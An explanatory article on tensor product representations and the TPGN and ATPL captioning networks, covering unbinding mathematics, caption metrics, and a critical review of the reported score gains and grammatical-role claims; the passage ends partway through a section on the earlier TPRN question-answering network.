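# Tensor Product Generation Networks and Attentive Tensor Product Learning

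## What is a tensor product representation, and how can a sentence be read out of one?

A tensor product representation (TPR) stores a structure made of symbols, such as a sentence, in one array of numbers and preserves each symbol's place in the structure. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed it in the late 1980s to show that the lists of numbers neural networks compute with could hold the strings and trees that linguists work with.

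Some thirty years later, two overlapping teams built TPR-based networks that write captions for photographs. Huang, Smolensky and colleagues (2017) presented the Tensor Product Generation Network (TPGN) in *Tensor Product Generation Networks for Deep NLP Modeling*. Huang, Deng and colleagues (2018) followed with ATPL in *Attentive Tensor Product Learning*, and also used it to label words by part of speech and to parse sentences. Both teams reported better captions than a standard network produced. More surprisingly, they also claimed that their networks had learned a good deal of grammar from ordinary captions, without grammatical labels.

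### From a sum of words to a sum of pairs

Most neural networks for language turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The easiest way to get a vector for a whole sentence is to add up the vectors of its words, but this loses the word order. Huang, Smolensky and colleagues illustrate the problem with "Jay saw Kay" and "Kay saw Jay". If Jay is (1,0), saw is (0,1) and Kay is (1,1), both sentences add up to (2,2), and you can't tell from the sum who saw whom.

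A TPR labels each word with a role before adding the vectors. A role is a place in the structure, such as subject, verb or object, and the word that occupies it is its filler. "Jay saw Kay" becomes the pairs Jay/subject, saw/verb and Kay/object. Each role has its own vector, as does each word.

To bind a filler vector f to a role vector r, one multiplies every number in f by every number in r and sets out the products in a grid, with a row for each number in f and a column for each number in r. This grid is the outer product of the two vectors, written f rᵀ. (The tensor product is the general form of the operation. One can apply it repeatedly to build trees, which neither captioning network needs.) The code for the sentence is the sum of the grids:

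S = Σ f rᵀ

Let the subject role be (1,0,0), the verb role (1,1,0) and the object role (0,0,1). Written row by row, the grids are:

- Jay as subject: [[1,0,0],[0,0,0]]
- saw as verb: [[0,0,0],[1,1,0]]
- Kay as object: [[0,0,1],[0,0,1]]

They add up to S = [[1,0,1],[1,1,1]]. If Jay and Kay trade places, the same arithmetic gives [[1,0,1],[2,1,0]]. The matrix changes because the same words and roles are paired differently.

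### Getting a word back out

Storing the pairs is only useful if one can recover them. The recovery step, unbinding, multiplies the matrix by a suitably chosen vector u:

f = S u

Multiplying each grid f rᵀ by u gives the filler f scaled by the dot product of r and u. S u is therefore a sum of all the fillers in the sentence, each weighted by the dot product of its role with u. To get Jay alone, u must have a dot product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with every other role. Such a vector is called the subject role's unbinding vector, or its dual.

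If the role vectors are all at right angles to one another and have length 1, each is its own unbinding vector. In the example, the subject and verb roles are not at right angles, because they overlap in their first number. Multiplying S by the subject's role vector, (1,0,0), therefore returns (1,1), an equal mix of Jay and saw. Since (1,1) is also Kay's vector in this example, a program that looked up the result in its word list would print Kay, the object of the sentence, as the subject.

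In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) calculated the size of this error. Unbinding role i with its own vector gives a result that also contains the filler of role j, with a weight of (rⱼ · rᵢ) / (rᵢ · rᵢ) relative to the correct filler. When unbinding the subject, that weight is 1. When unbinding the verb, it is one half, because S times (1,1,0) is (1,2), or one part Jay to two parts saw.

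If the role vectors are the columns of a matrix R, the unbinding vectors are the rows of its inverse.

| Role | Role vector | Unbinding vector u | S u | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | (1,0,0) | (1,−1,0) | (1,0) | Jay |
| Verb | (1,1,0) | (0,1,0) | (0,1) | saw |
| Object | (0,0,1) | (0,0,1) | (1,1) | Kay |

The inverse exists only if the role vectors are linearly independent, which means that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose the verb role were (1,0,1), the sum of the subject and object roles. Any u with a dot product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role would then also have a dot product of 1 with the verb role, so reading out the subject would always give Jay's vector plus saw's. Smolensky proved that linear independence is enough for exact recovery, provided each role has one filler. The filler vectors don't have to be linearly independent.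 In the example, Kay's vector is the sum of the other two, and all the words are still recovered correctly.

Role vectors must be at least n numbers long for n roles to be independent. If there are more roles than numbers in each vector, one can still unbind approximately by using a pseudo-inverse in place of the inverse, but the errors grow as the roles become harder to tell apart. Smolensky considered this gradual decline an advantage over a memory with a fixed number of slots, which works perfectly until it is full and then can store nothing more.

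### Producing a sentence one role at a time

Both captioning networks rely on the fact that repeated unbinding can produce a sentence. Multiplying S by the subject's unbinding vector gives (1,0), which a lookup maps to the word Jay. In the same way, multiplying S by the verb's unbinding vector gives saw, and multiplying S by the object's gives Kay. One can leave S unchanged or subtract each word's grid after reading out the word. Subtracting the grid for Jay leaves [[0,0,1],[1,1,1]], from which the other two unbinding vectors still return the right words.

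At each step t, the procedure needs a matrix Sₜ, which holds the content still to be expressed, and an unbinding vector uₜ, which picks out the next word. TPGN computes each with a separate recurrent subnetwork, while ATPL computes both with the help of attention, a mechanism for weighting parts of the input.

The matrix S is a sum, and the order of its terms doesn't matter, so S doesn't specify that the subject comes before the verb. In this scheme, word order comes entirely from the sequence of unbinding vectors uₜ. If the roles are grammatical, that sequence outlines the sentence's syntax, such as subject, verb, object, which is why both teams looked for grammar in these vectors.

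But the roles need not be grammatical, because the mathematics works for any set of roles. Smolensky discusses several. The most obvious is position in the string, so that "aba" has a in first place, b in second and a in third. Another defines a role by its neighbours ("preceded by x and followed by y"), which suits sound patterns in language but cannot distinguish "aaa" from "aaaa". A network that used purely positional roles could still write good sentences by successive unbinding, and its unbinding vectors would correspond to "first", "second", "third" and so on. One can only find out whether a trained network uses positions, grammatical categories or a mixture by examining it.

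### Where the method came from

Smolensky was at the University of Colorado when the 1990 paper appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The work began as a reply to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks were inadequate models of the mind because they could not properly represent structured thoughts. Smolensky agreed that structure mattered, but did not want networks that merely imitated conventional symbol-processing programs, because they would inherit those programs' brittleness. *The Harmonic Mind* (2006), a two-volume book with the linguist Géraldine Legendre, collects the research that followed. Smolensky later held posts at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft (Harvard University, 2025), and was on leave from Johns Hopkins and working at Microsoft Research when the team built TPGN.

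Researchers still use TPRs, now often to analyse networks that others have trained. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted TPRs to the internal states that several models produce for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object as the roles. The fit accounted for over 90% of the variation in those states in models designed to encode whole sentences, and over 60% in general language models. They chose the roles by hand, so the result shows how well a given set of roles describes a network but leaves open whether a network would arrive at those roles by itself.

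### The standard captioner

The main alternative to TPGN is the CNN-LSTM captioner, which has no roles or fillers. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues built it from two existing kinds of network in *Show and Tell* (2014). A convolutional neural network (CNN), already trained to classify photographs, turns the image into a single vector. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) then writes the caption word by word.

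An LSTM is a recurrent network, meaning that it applies the same computation at every step and passes the result forward. This result is its hidden state, a fixed-length vector that serves as the network's memory. At each step the network computes a new hidden state from the old one and the latest input, so the vector has to hold everything the network retains about the picture and the words it has already written. Gates, which are sets of multipliers between 0 and 1, control how much of the stored content to keep, how much new input to let in and how much to pass on as output. They also largely solve a problem with simpler recurrent networks, which are hard to train because the training signal tends to vanish or explode over many steps.

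The captioner receives the image vector once, followed by a start symbol. It assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and a word chosen using those probabilities becomes the next input. This repeats until a stop symbol is chosen. Vinyals and colleagues used beam search, keeping the 20 best partial captions at each step. The network is trained on photographs with captions written by people, and its weights are adjusted to make each correct next word more probable.

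An LSTM trained in this way may well learn a lot of grammar, but that grammar is hard to find because a single hidden state carries the content of the picture, the words so far and whatever determines the next word. A design with a separate vector for selecting the next word at least gives researchers an obvious place to look.

### The captions and the scores

Both teams trained and tested their captioners on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs from the website Flickr. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes how paid online workers wrote the captions, five for most images. The workers had to describe the important parts of the scene in at least eight words. They were told not to begin with "There is", give people names, guess what someone might be saying or describe what might have happened before or after. These rules produce a rather narrow kind of English,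 and many captions are noun phrases rather than full sentences, such as "a man standing in a room with a suitcase".

Both teams split 123,287 images with public captions into 113,287 for training, 5,000 for validation (checking a model during development) and 5,000 for the final test. The validation and test sets follow Karpathy and Fei-Fei (2014), in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*. The vocabulary has 8,791 words, the number left after Karpathy and Fei-Fei dropped every word that occurred fewer than five times in the training captions.

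The scores for the captions are automatic. Each compares a machine's caption with the human captions for the same image.

BLEU-n measures the share of the machine's runs of words that also occur in a human caption. It computes this share for each run length from 1 to n, then combines the shares in a geometric mean, with a penalty for captions that are too short. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it occurs in any single human caption. Suppose the machine writes "a man on a horse" and the only human caption is "a man riding a horse". Four of the five single words match, and two of the four pairs, so BLEU-2 is the square root of 0.8 × 0.5, about 0.63. None of the three-word runs match, so BLEU-3 is zero, even though most people would accept the caption. Researchers therefore compute BLEU over a whole test set rather than caption by caption.

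Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR for machine translation. It pairs up individual words in the two texts. In the version used for COCO, synonyms, paraphrases and different forms of the same word also count as matches. The score combines precision (how much of the machine's caption has a match) with recall (how much of the human caption does), and drops when the matching words are scattered or out of order.

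*CIDEr* (2014) introduced a measure specifically for image descriptions. It compares runs of one to four words and gives more weight to runs that are rare across the collection, so "accordion" counts for more than "on a". It then averages the similarity over all the human captions for the image. The COCO version multiplies the result by ten, so a score of 1 is far below the maximum.

Chen and colleagues also scored human captions by collecting one extra caption for each test image and comparing it with the usual five. The human captions got 0.663 on BLEU-1, 0.217 on BLEU-4, 0.252 on METEOR and 0.854 on CIDEr. When human captions were compared with 40 human-written captions per image, BLEU-4 rose to 0.471. People describe the same picture in many different ways, and these measures give higher scores to wording that resembles the available examples. A high score is decent evidence that a caption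 is typical of what people write but much weaker evidence that it is accurate, and none of the measures tests grammar directly.

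## How does the Tensor Product Generation Network write a caption, and how much did it gain?

In TPGN, one subnetwork produces the matrix and another produces the unbinding vectors, but training determines what the matrix and vectors contain. Huang and colleagues supplied no role vectors or grammatical labels and imposed no penalty for storing something other than a TPR. They therefore call the design TPR-capable, meaning that the network could learn to write captions by unbinding but may learn something else.

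An earlier question-answering network, which Smolensky, He and Deng built with Hamid Palangi, was stricter because it required the code for each input word to be a literal product of a filler and a role. The looser design lets a network depart from TPRs wherever something else works better. A name like "unbinding vector" therefore describes what the designers intended, and the trained network may do something different. Huang and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the trained matrix is a TPR.

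### From photograph to next word

Huang and colleagues illustrate the intended operation with the caption "a man standing in a room with a suitcase". After the network has generated "a man", the matrix should contain the word "standing" bound to a verb role, along with the other word-role pairs. The unbinding subnetwork should output the unbinding vector for the verb role, and multiplying the matrix by that vector should give the filler vector for "standing".

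ResNet-152, a 152-layer CNN, first turns the picture into 2,048 numbers. TPGN subtracts their average over all pictures and multiplies the result by a table of learned weights to get 625 numbers, arranged as a 25×25 matrix called Ŝ₀. The picture enters the computation only here, so anything in the caption that is specific to the picture must come from this matrix. The unbinding subnetwork has its own state, p, a list of 25 numbers that all start at zero. For the first word, a start symbol takes the place of the previous word.

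The network then goes through the same steps for every word:

1. The sentence subnetwork, an LSTM, computes a new matrix Ŝₜ from the previous matrix, the previous p and the previous word.
2. The unbinding subnetwork, a smaller LSTM, computes a new pₜ from the same inputs.
3. A layer of learned weights expands pₜ into the unbinding vector uₜ, which has 625 numbers between −1 and 1.
4. The network multiplies Sₜ, an enlarged version of the matrix, by uₜ. The result is the filler vector fₜ = Sₜ uₜ, also 625 numbers long.
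5. An output matrix turns fₜ into a score for each word in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The chosen word becomes an input to both LSTMs at the next step.

Training adjusts the two LSTMs together, working backwards from errors in the predicted words.

### Does the network cross off the words it has used?

Each gate in the sentence subnetwork depends on a weighted sum of the inputs. If e is the vector for the previous word and A, B and C are tables of learned weights, then

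gate = σ(A pₜ₋₁ − B eₜ₋₁ + C Ŝₜ₋₁)

where σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1. A similar sum, squeezed to between −1 and 1, supplies the candidate new content g. The gates then combine old and new, number by number:

cₜ = forget · cₜ₋₁ + input · gₜ

Ŝₜ = output · tanh(cₜ)

The unbinding subnetwork works the same way, except that it multiplies the matrix Ŝₜ₋₁ by a learned vector of 25 numbers to reduce it to the size of p.

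The minus sign before the previous word is unusual. The first preprint of *Tensor Product Generation Networks* (Huang, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017) suggested that the matrix could update itself by subtracting the contribution of the word just produced, as one can subtract the grid for Jay after reading out "Jay". The minus sign doesn't affect what the network can learn, although it looks like that subtraction. The weights in B start at random values and training can reverse the sign of any of them, so a network with a plus sign could learn exactly the same functions. If TPGN removes used words from its matrix, it does so because training produced weights that have this effect.

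It seems to have found them only in part. The first preprint lists faulty captions, including "a kitchen with a stove and a stove" and one that mentions the same large window twice. Huang and colleagues suspected that the network had not properly learned to remove words after producing them, and proposed changing the network or its training to encourage erasure. This is plausible, but captioners without any unbinding also produce repetitions. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) tested a group of LSTM captioners with attention on a photograph of a boat in an odd place, and one of the resulting captions was "a blue of a building with a blue and blue umbrella".

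### Twenty-five readings of one small matrix

The unbinding vector uₜ has 625 numbers, but the matrix Ŝₜ has only 25 columns, so the two can't be multiplied directly. Huang and colleagues therefore placed 25 copies of Ŝₜ along the diagonal of a 625×625 matrix and filled the rest with zeros. Multiplying this matrix by uₜ is the same as cutting uₜ into 25 equal pieces, multiplying Ŝₜ by each piece and joining the results end to end.

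A 2×2 example shows the effect. Let Ŝ be [[1,0],[1,1]] and let u be (1,0,0,1). Multiplying Ŝ by the first half of u, (1,0), gives (1,1), and multiplying the same matrix by the second half, (0,1), gives (0,1). Joining the two results gives the filler vector (1,1,0,1).

In the theory, multiplying by one unbinding vector returns one filler. TPGN makes 25 such multiplications for every word, so its 625×625 matrix can be treated as a TPR only loosely. A sum of n filler-role grids has a rank (the number of linearly independent rows) of at most n. The large matrix has 25 copies of Ŝₜ along its diagonal, so its rank is 25 times that of Ŝₜ, or at least 25 unless Ŝₜ is all zeros. It therefore cannot equal the TPR of a caption with fewer than 25 words, and TPGN's captions are usually about ten words long.

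The small matrix could still be a TPR, with fillers of 25 numbers and up to 25 independent roles. For unbinding to work as it does in the theory, all 25 pieces of uₜ would have to be multiples of a single unbinding vector, and the 25 readings would then return the same filler at different strengths. The term "TPR-capable" is fair because the network can learn this, but the network can also learn 25 unrelated pieces and build each word from a mixture of readings. Huang and colleagues analysed uₜ as a whole and did not report whether its pieces are multiples of one vector.

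TPGN's sentence subnetwork is in effect an ordinary LSTM with a hidden state of 625 numbers. The weights in C connect every one of these numbers to every other, so arranging them in a square rather than a list makes no difference to the subnetwork's own update. The square shape matters only where the matrix multiplies a vector, in the gates of the unbinding subnetwork and in the final product Sₜuₜ.

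TPGN has about 3 million learned weights, calculated from its published dimensions and excluding the word vectors and some small constants. The unbinding subnetwork has only about 21,000 of these. Its 625 output numbers depend entirely on the 25 numbers in pₜ, so they can vary in far fewer ways than 625 independent numbers could.

The published description of the output matrix is inconsistent. Huang and colleagues took word vectors from GloVe, a public collection, and set the output matrix equal to the table of these vectors with its rows and columns swapped. A word's score would then be the dot product of fₜ with that word's vector, which would tie each filler closely to a particular word. But the printed word table has 25 numbers per word, while the output matrix needs 625 per word to multiply fₜ. The first preprint gives the output matrix 25 numbers per word, which matches the word table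 but not fₜ. Anyone rebuilding the network from either version would have to guess what the program did.

### The gain over a standard captioner

For comparison, Huang and colleagues used a CNN-LSTM captioner with the same kind of ResNet features, which they describe as their own re-implementation. The published scores and those from the first preprint were:

| Measure | CNN-LSTM | TPGN, published version | TPGN, first preprint |
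|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.698 | 0.709 | 0.729 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.525 | 0.539 | 0.553 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.390 | 0.406 | 0.407 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.292 | 0.305 | 0.302 |
| METEOR | 0.238 | 0.243 | 0.257 |
| CIDEr | 0.889 | 0.909 | 0.905 |

The published version of TPGN beats the CNN-LSTM on every measure, by about 2% on METEOR and CIDEr and by 1.6% to 4.5% on BLEU. It has slightly more parameters and takes roughly 50% longer to train.

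Huang and colleagues report that TPGN's improvement in BLEU-n grows with n, and conclude that TPGN is particularly good at longer runs of words. The relative gains do grow, from 1.6% for BLEU-1 to 2.7%, 4.1% and 4.5% for BLEU-2 to BLEU-4, but the absolute gains (0.011, 0.014, 0.016 and 0.013) peak at BLEU-3.

BLEU-4 also doesn't measure four-word runs alone, because it averages them with shorter ones. If neither system lost points for short captions, the published scores imply that the share of three-word runs matching a human caption rose from 21.5% to 23.0% with TPGN, and the share of four-word runs from 12.3% to 12.9%. TPGN improved on longer phrases, but the scores give little reason to think it is especially good at them.

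### How solid is the gain?

Huang and colleagues report one set of scores for each system, with no repeated training runs or significance test. Copies of the same network trained from different random weights usually get slightly different scores. Rennie and colleagues trained a more advanced captioner from four random starts, and the standard deviation of its CIDEr score was between 0.002 and 0.005, depending on the training method. If TPGN's score varies by a similar amount, luck alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 0.020.

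Differences in settings are a more serious worry. Vinyals and colleagues tuned their original LSTM captioner for a 2015 competition and raised its BLEU-4 from 0.277 to 0.321 and its CIDEr from 0.855 to 0.998. Part of the gain came from a better image network and from combining several trained captioners. But keeping fewer partial captions during beam search added about 0.02 to BLEU-4, more than the 0.013 that separates TPGN from its baseline. Huang and colleagues don't report how TPGN searched for its captions.

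The TPGN team's "re-implementation" of the baseline, a standard LSTM fed with ResNet-152 features, has the same six scores that Zhe Gan, Chuang Gan and colleagues (2016) had already published for such a network in *Semantic Compositional Networks for Visual Captioning*. The numbers probably come from a single trained network, because two networks trained separately are unlikely to agree to three decimal places on six measures, and He and Deng worked on both papers. Huang and colleagues instead take the match as proof that their baseline was up to standard.

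If so, some of TPGN's advantage could come from differences in setup rather than from its architecture. For example, Gan and colleagues searched with a beam of five captions and started from different word vectors, word2vec.

A better-tuned LSTM would have been a stronger baseline. The simplest captioner in Rennie and colleagues' experiments was an LSTM that received one ResNet vector per picture and had no attention. With ordinary training, the best of four runs matched TPGN's CIDEr of 0.909 on the same test images by choosing the most likely word at each step. With beam search, it reached a CIDEr of 0.940 and a METEOR of 0.252, both higher than TPGN's, but its BLEU-4 of 0.296 was lower. The two systems differ in several details, including the image network, so this isn't a controlled test either, but it does show that an LSTM without roles or unbinding could score about as well as TPGN.

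### The scores in the first preprint

The September 2017 preprint compares TPGN with the same baseline scores, but its gains on BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 are 0.031, 0.028, 0.017 and 0.010, so they shrink as the phrases get longer. Only the published version's scores support the claim about longer phrases. The preprint's METEOR score is 0.019 above the baseline, compared with 0.005 in the published version. The BLEU-4 and CIDEr scores barely changed between versions, which makes them the most dependable part of the result.

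The new scores had appeared by October 2017 in a companion paper on telling people from machines, *A Neural-Symbolic Approach to Design of CAPTCHA* (Huang, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017). None of the papers explains the revision.

Both the first preprint and the published paper count the parts of speech in TPGN's captions for the 5,000 test images, and the counts are identical, including 16,683 nouns and 3,558 verbs. A retrained network would almost certainly have written different captions with different counts. Either the team calculated the scores differently in the two versions, or the grammatical analysis in the published paper describes an earlier network than the one that produced the published scores.

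### Why compare only with a plain LSTM?

Huang and colleagues cite five papers that had already reported much better captioners. Gan and colleagues had raised CIDEr to 0.952 just by replacing a standard LSTM's ResNet features with a list of detected tags, and to 1.012 with a network designed around the tags. Rennie and colleagues reached 1.140 by combining attention with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the network directly for captions with high CIDEr scores.

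Huang and colleagues attribute most of these improvements to better image features, reinforcement learning, more complex attention and combinations of several networks. They argue that TPGN should be compared with an LSTM, because such systems still had an LSTM at their core and TPGN replaces the LSTM. They also value TPGN for being easier to interpret.

This design is reasonable, because comparing TPGN with a captioner trained by reinforcement learning would mostly have measured the benefit of reinforcement learning. But a study that rests on one comparison needs to control it tightly, with equal tuning, the same word vectors and search method, and several training runs for each model. The published paper doesn't do this.

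The argument also assumes that an improvement to the core would still help in a stronger system, and the paper contains no test of that. In Rennie and colleagues' experiments, beam search added 0.031 to the CIDEr score of the simplest LSTM after ordinary training, but nothing after reinforcement learning. TPGN's gain of 0.020 might or might not have carried over to a stronger system. The scores do support the more modest claim that one can build a captioner around an unbinding step without making its captions worse.

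### Captioning since then

In 2017, machines were still so much worse than people at captioning images that Huang and colleagues proposed captioning as a security check. Users would describe photographs that TPGN had described badly, and the check would accept as human anyone whose description scored above 0.3 on SPICE, where TPGN averaged 0.18. SPICE scores a caption on the objects, attributes and relations it mentions.

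Long, detailed captions from general vision-language models have since become the norm. In *CAPEval*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) use a language model to check these captions against a list of facts, counting how many facts a caption mentions and how many of those it gets right. *Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns* (2025) also describes a move to language models as judges, made because measures like BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr often fail to capture meaning or detect factual errors.

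## Did the network learn grammatical roles?

TPGN's captions scored only slightly higher than a standard network's, so much of the interest in TPGN comes from a claim about how it produces them. Huang and colleagues say it can be interpreted as "generating sequences of grammatical categories and retrieving words by their ...". If so, the unbinding subnetwork determines, for example, that a verb comes next, and the matrix supplies a verb that fits the picture. The network would have had to learn these categories without being given them.

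All the evidence comes from the unbinding vectors. Huang and colleagues ran the trained network, collected the vector uₜ used to generate each word, and compared these vectors with the words' parts of speech.

### Seventeen regions

The researchers began with the first 1,000 words of the test captions, which a standard parser sorted into 17 parts of speech. They report that one can divide the 625-dimensional space of the vectors into 17 regions, and that on average 76.3% of the words in a region share a part of speech. For comparison, 360 of the 1,000 words are nouns, so always guessing "noun" would be right 36% of the time.

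The published paper doesn't explain how it drew the regions, so it's unclear what their match with the parts of speech shows. If an algorithm found the regions without using the part-of-speech labels, the match would mean that the network keeps its categories in separate areas of the vector space, but if the algorithm used the labels, the match would only mean that the vectors contain enough information to predict them.

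It probably used the labels. In one version of the companion paper on CAPTCHAs, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a word's part of speech from its unbinding vector, using labels for 4,000 sentences. On another 1,000 sentences it was right 76.3% of the time, exactly the figure in the published paper. (The vectors in this experiment came from a TPGN that was reproducing sentences from an LSTM encoder, with no photographs involved.)

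This is still a respectable result, because the network computes uₜ before it chooses the word. Accuracy rose above 92% when the classifier also received the vectors of neighbouring words, and a recurrent classifier that read the whole sequence reached 97.7%. These higher figures are weaker evidence about roles, because TPGN computes each unbinding vector partly from the previous word. The vector that follows "bench" can therefore reveal that the previous word was "bench", which makes that word's part of speech easy to infer.

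### Two clusters, then ten

The next analysis is better evidence because it formed groups without using grammatical labels. Huang and colleagues collected about 1.2 million unbinding vectors by running TPGN on the training images. They grouped the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres among the points, then repeatedly assigns each point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. They then assigned each vector from the test captions to the nearest centre.

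K-means always returns as many clusters as one requests, so the clusters are informative only if they match known categories. With two clusters, one produced mostly nouns, pronouns, articles and adjectives, and the other mostly verbs, prepositions, conjunctions and adverbs. Of 39,488 words in the test captions, 37,939 (96%) fit this division. Putting every word in the noun-like cluster would have scored 70%. Adjectives were the least regular of the common categories, at 88%.

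Huang and colleagues point out that verbs, prepositions and conjunctions can all come before a noun phrase. One could equally describe the division as separating words inside noun phrases from words that link those phrases.

The first word of a caption, always an article or similar word, is an exception because its vector sometimes falls in one cluster and sometimes in the other. The 96% figure seems to exclude these first words. In the first preprint, the opening "a" is in the verb-like cluster in four of five sample captions, yet the count for all 5,000 captions includes only 176 misplaced articles. If first words in general behaved like those five, the share of all words that fit would be nearer 88%. The published paper repeats the preprint's counts, so it is not a second test.

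For a finer analysis, Huang and colleagues asked for ten clusters and inspected the first 100 captions by hand:

| Cluster | What its vectors produced |
|---|---|
| 2 | First word of the caption (100%) |
| 3 | Second word of the caption (100%) |
| 7 | Nouns 88%, adjectives 9% |
| 9 | Determiners 90%, nouns 10% |
| 1 | Nouns 54%, determiners 43% |
| 5 | Determiners 50%, nouns 19%, prepositions 15% |
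| 4 | Spatial prepositions 72%, other prepositions 19% |
| 0 | Prepositions 64%, full stops 16%, verbs 14% |
| 6 | Prepositions 59%, full stops 14% |
| 8 | Verbs 37%, prepositions 36%, full stops 20% |

The two cleanest clusters reflect word position rather than grammar. Cluster 3, for example, contains "man", "bunch" and "wooden", which have in common only that they come second in their captions. Huang and colleagues describe the network's roles as a hybrid, positional for the first two words and grammatical afterwards. The positional roles may arise because the unbinding subnetwork begins every caption from the same state and start symbol, so its earliest vectors are inevitably similar.

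Three or four of the other eight clusters correspond well to a part of speech. No cluster is mainly for verbs, even though the designers used the verb role as their example of what the network should learn.

In the preprint's five sample captions, the word "a" appears in clusters 1, 2, 5 and 9, which suggests that the clusters represent something more abstract than the identity of the next word. They don't quite match parts of speech either, since "a" falls in cluster 9 in "with a toilet" and cluster 1 in "on a track".

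The unbinding subnetwork receives the previous word, so it could sort many of its vectors correctly by reacting to that word alone. In those captions, "a" appears 13 times, and a noun or adjective follows it every time. Knowing that a noun tends to follow "a" is grammatical knowledge, but a table of which words follow which would also contain it. Huang and colleagues don't report how well the previous word predicts the clusters.

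The TPGN paper also did not cluster the hidden states of the baseline LSTM. This is the more serious gap, because the paper presents TPGN as interpretable in a way that standard LSTMs are not. An LSTM that writes fluent captions must also have some way to produce nouns where nouns belong. If its hidden states separate nouns from verbs just as well, the separation can't be attributed to the unbinding step.

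### Recurring sequences

In the first preprint, Huang and colleagues also looked at the order of the clusters. Cluster 9 followed by cluster 7 gives a determiner and a noun, such as "a dog". A longer pattern, which occurs in 27% of the captions they examined, produces a noun phrase, a preposition and another noun phrase. It starts with cluster 9, followed by one or more vectors from cluster 7, one from cluster 0 or 8, optionally one from cluster 1, and one or more from cluster 7. Their example is "a yellow yellow umbrella with a man", part of a caption about a woman holding the umbrella.

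They compare such patterns to subroutines learned by the unbinding subnetwork, and call its output a kind of language model over roles instead of words. But photograph captions are full of noun phrases joined by prepositions, so if clusters even roughly follow parts of speech, sequences of clusters will repeat wherever sequences of parts of speech do. Supporting the comparison with subroutines would require evidence that the subnetwork continues a pattern when the words change. The subnetwork receives both the previous word and the matrix at every step, so the patterns may depend on those inputs.

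The doubled "yellow" is more interesting because the role account offers an explanation. If the matrix still contains "yellow" after the network has written it, and the next unbinding vector is again from cluster 7, the multiplication can return "yellow" a second time. This fits the team's suspicion of faulty erasure. One could test whether "yellow" is still recoverable from the matrix after its first use, but the preprint reports no such test.

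### Three nouns in one role

Another of the preprint's sample captions, "a wooden bench with a lot of books on it", exposes a difficulty with treating the clusters as roles. Its ten words fall into six clusters:

| Cluster | Words |
|---|---|
| 2 | the first "a" |
| 3 | "wooden" |
| 7 | "bench", "lot", "books" |
| 8 | "with", "of", "on" |
| 9 | the second "a" |
| 1 | "it" |

Suppose that the matrix were a fixed TPR of the whole caption, with one role per cluster. The three nouns in cluster 7 would then share a role vector r₇, and their part of the matrix would be

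(f_bench + f_lot + f_books) r₇ᵀ

Multiplying by the unbinding vector u₇ gives

S u₇ = f_bench + f_lot + f_books

The result is a blend of three words that doesn't indicate that "bench" comes first. "With", "of" and "on" would blend the same way in cluster 8. Smolensky's guarantee of exact recovery requires one filler per role, and when the roles are parts of speech, almost any caption with two nouns breaks that condition.

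There are two good replies. One is that vectors in the same cluster are similar but not identical. The vector for "bench" might unbind a role like "first noun" and the vector for "books" a role like "third noun", with k-means grouping them because they are close. Huang and colleagues' own example requires something like this, since they suggest that "a room with a suitcase" could fill five roles, with separate ones for the first and second determiner and the first and second noun. But if TPGN works this way, its roles are finer than the clusters, and the finding that a cluster is 88% nouns doesn't identify those roles.

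The other reply is that the matrix changes at every step. At the third word it might hold only "bench" in the noun role, and by the sixth it might hold "lot" there instead. This would avoid the blend, but the choice of the next word would then depend much more on the matrix and less on the unbinding vector. That would weaken the idea that the network stores a plan and retrieves words from it by category.

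An experiment could separate these possibilities by replacing every unbinding vector with the centre of its cluster and having the network write its captions again. If the captions hardly changed, the clusters would be functioning as roles, and the changing matrix would have to distinguish one noun from another. If the captions became much worse, the differences within clusters would matter. Huang and colleagues report no such experiment, so their evidence is a correlation between vectors and words.

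### Subject and object

Even a perfect match with parts of speech would not show that the network learned grammatical roles. In "Jay saw Kay", both names are nouns, so a noun role would hold both without recording who saw whom. To record that, a network needs grammatical roles such as subject and object, or positions that serve the same purpose.

The published TPGN paper does claim that uₜ can be used to distinguish subject from object, and says the ATPL paper shows this. But the ATPL paper reports results for captioning, part-of-speech tagging and parsing, and never compares the vectors of subjects with those of objects. The CAPTCHA paper doesn't compare them either.

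ATPL's parsing results don't show that the unbinding vectors alone separate subjects from objects. One can usually work out the subject of an English sentence from its parse tree, but the parser learned from labelled trees and used part-of-speech tags alongside the vectors.

A proper test would also have to rule out position. The second word of every caption is in cluster 3, and captions often start with an article followed by the person doing something, so a network that tracked only word position could seem to recognise subjects. In "a man riding a bike", for example, "man" is in cluster 3 and "bike" in cluster 1, which could reflect either their positions or the difference between the rider and the thing ridden. The test would need captions in which subjects and objects occur at the same positions, preferably with the same nouns in both roles.

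### A network that has to use roles

The group's earlier question-answering network, the Tensor Product Recurrent Network (TPRN), came closest to a test of whether learned roles distinguish subject from object. *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations* (Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017) describes the network, which takes a passage and a question and marks the words of the passage that answer the question. For each word, it computes a mixture of 100 learned symbols and a mixture of 20 learned roles, then multiplies the two vectors to form a grid. A penalty during training favours using one symbol and one role over mixing many.

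TPRN's roles are therefore explicit, and nobody has to find them by clustering. The symbols and roles have no meaning before training, and the network learns from questions and answers without grammatical labels. Palangi and colleagues then looked at which words used which role in the questions:

- Of the words that strongly activated role 9, 96% were determiners.
- Of the words assigned to role 17, 82% were verbs or adjectives, but only 4% of all verbs had this role.
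- Role 10 separated every "area" from every "areas", which suggests a plural role.
- Role 1 covered phrases such as "how many teams".

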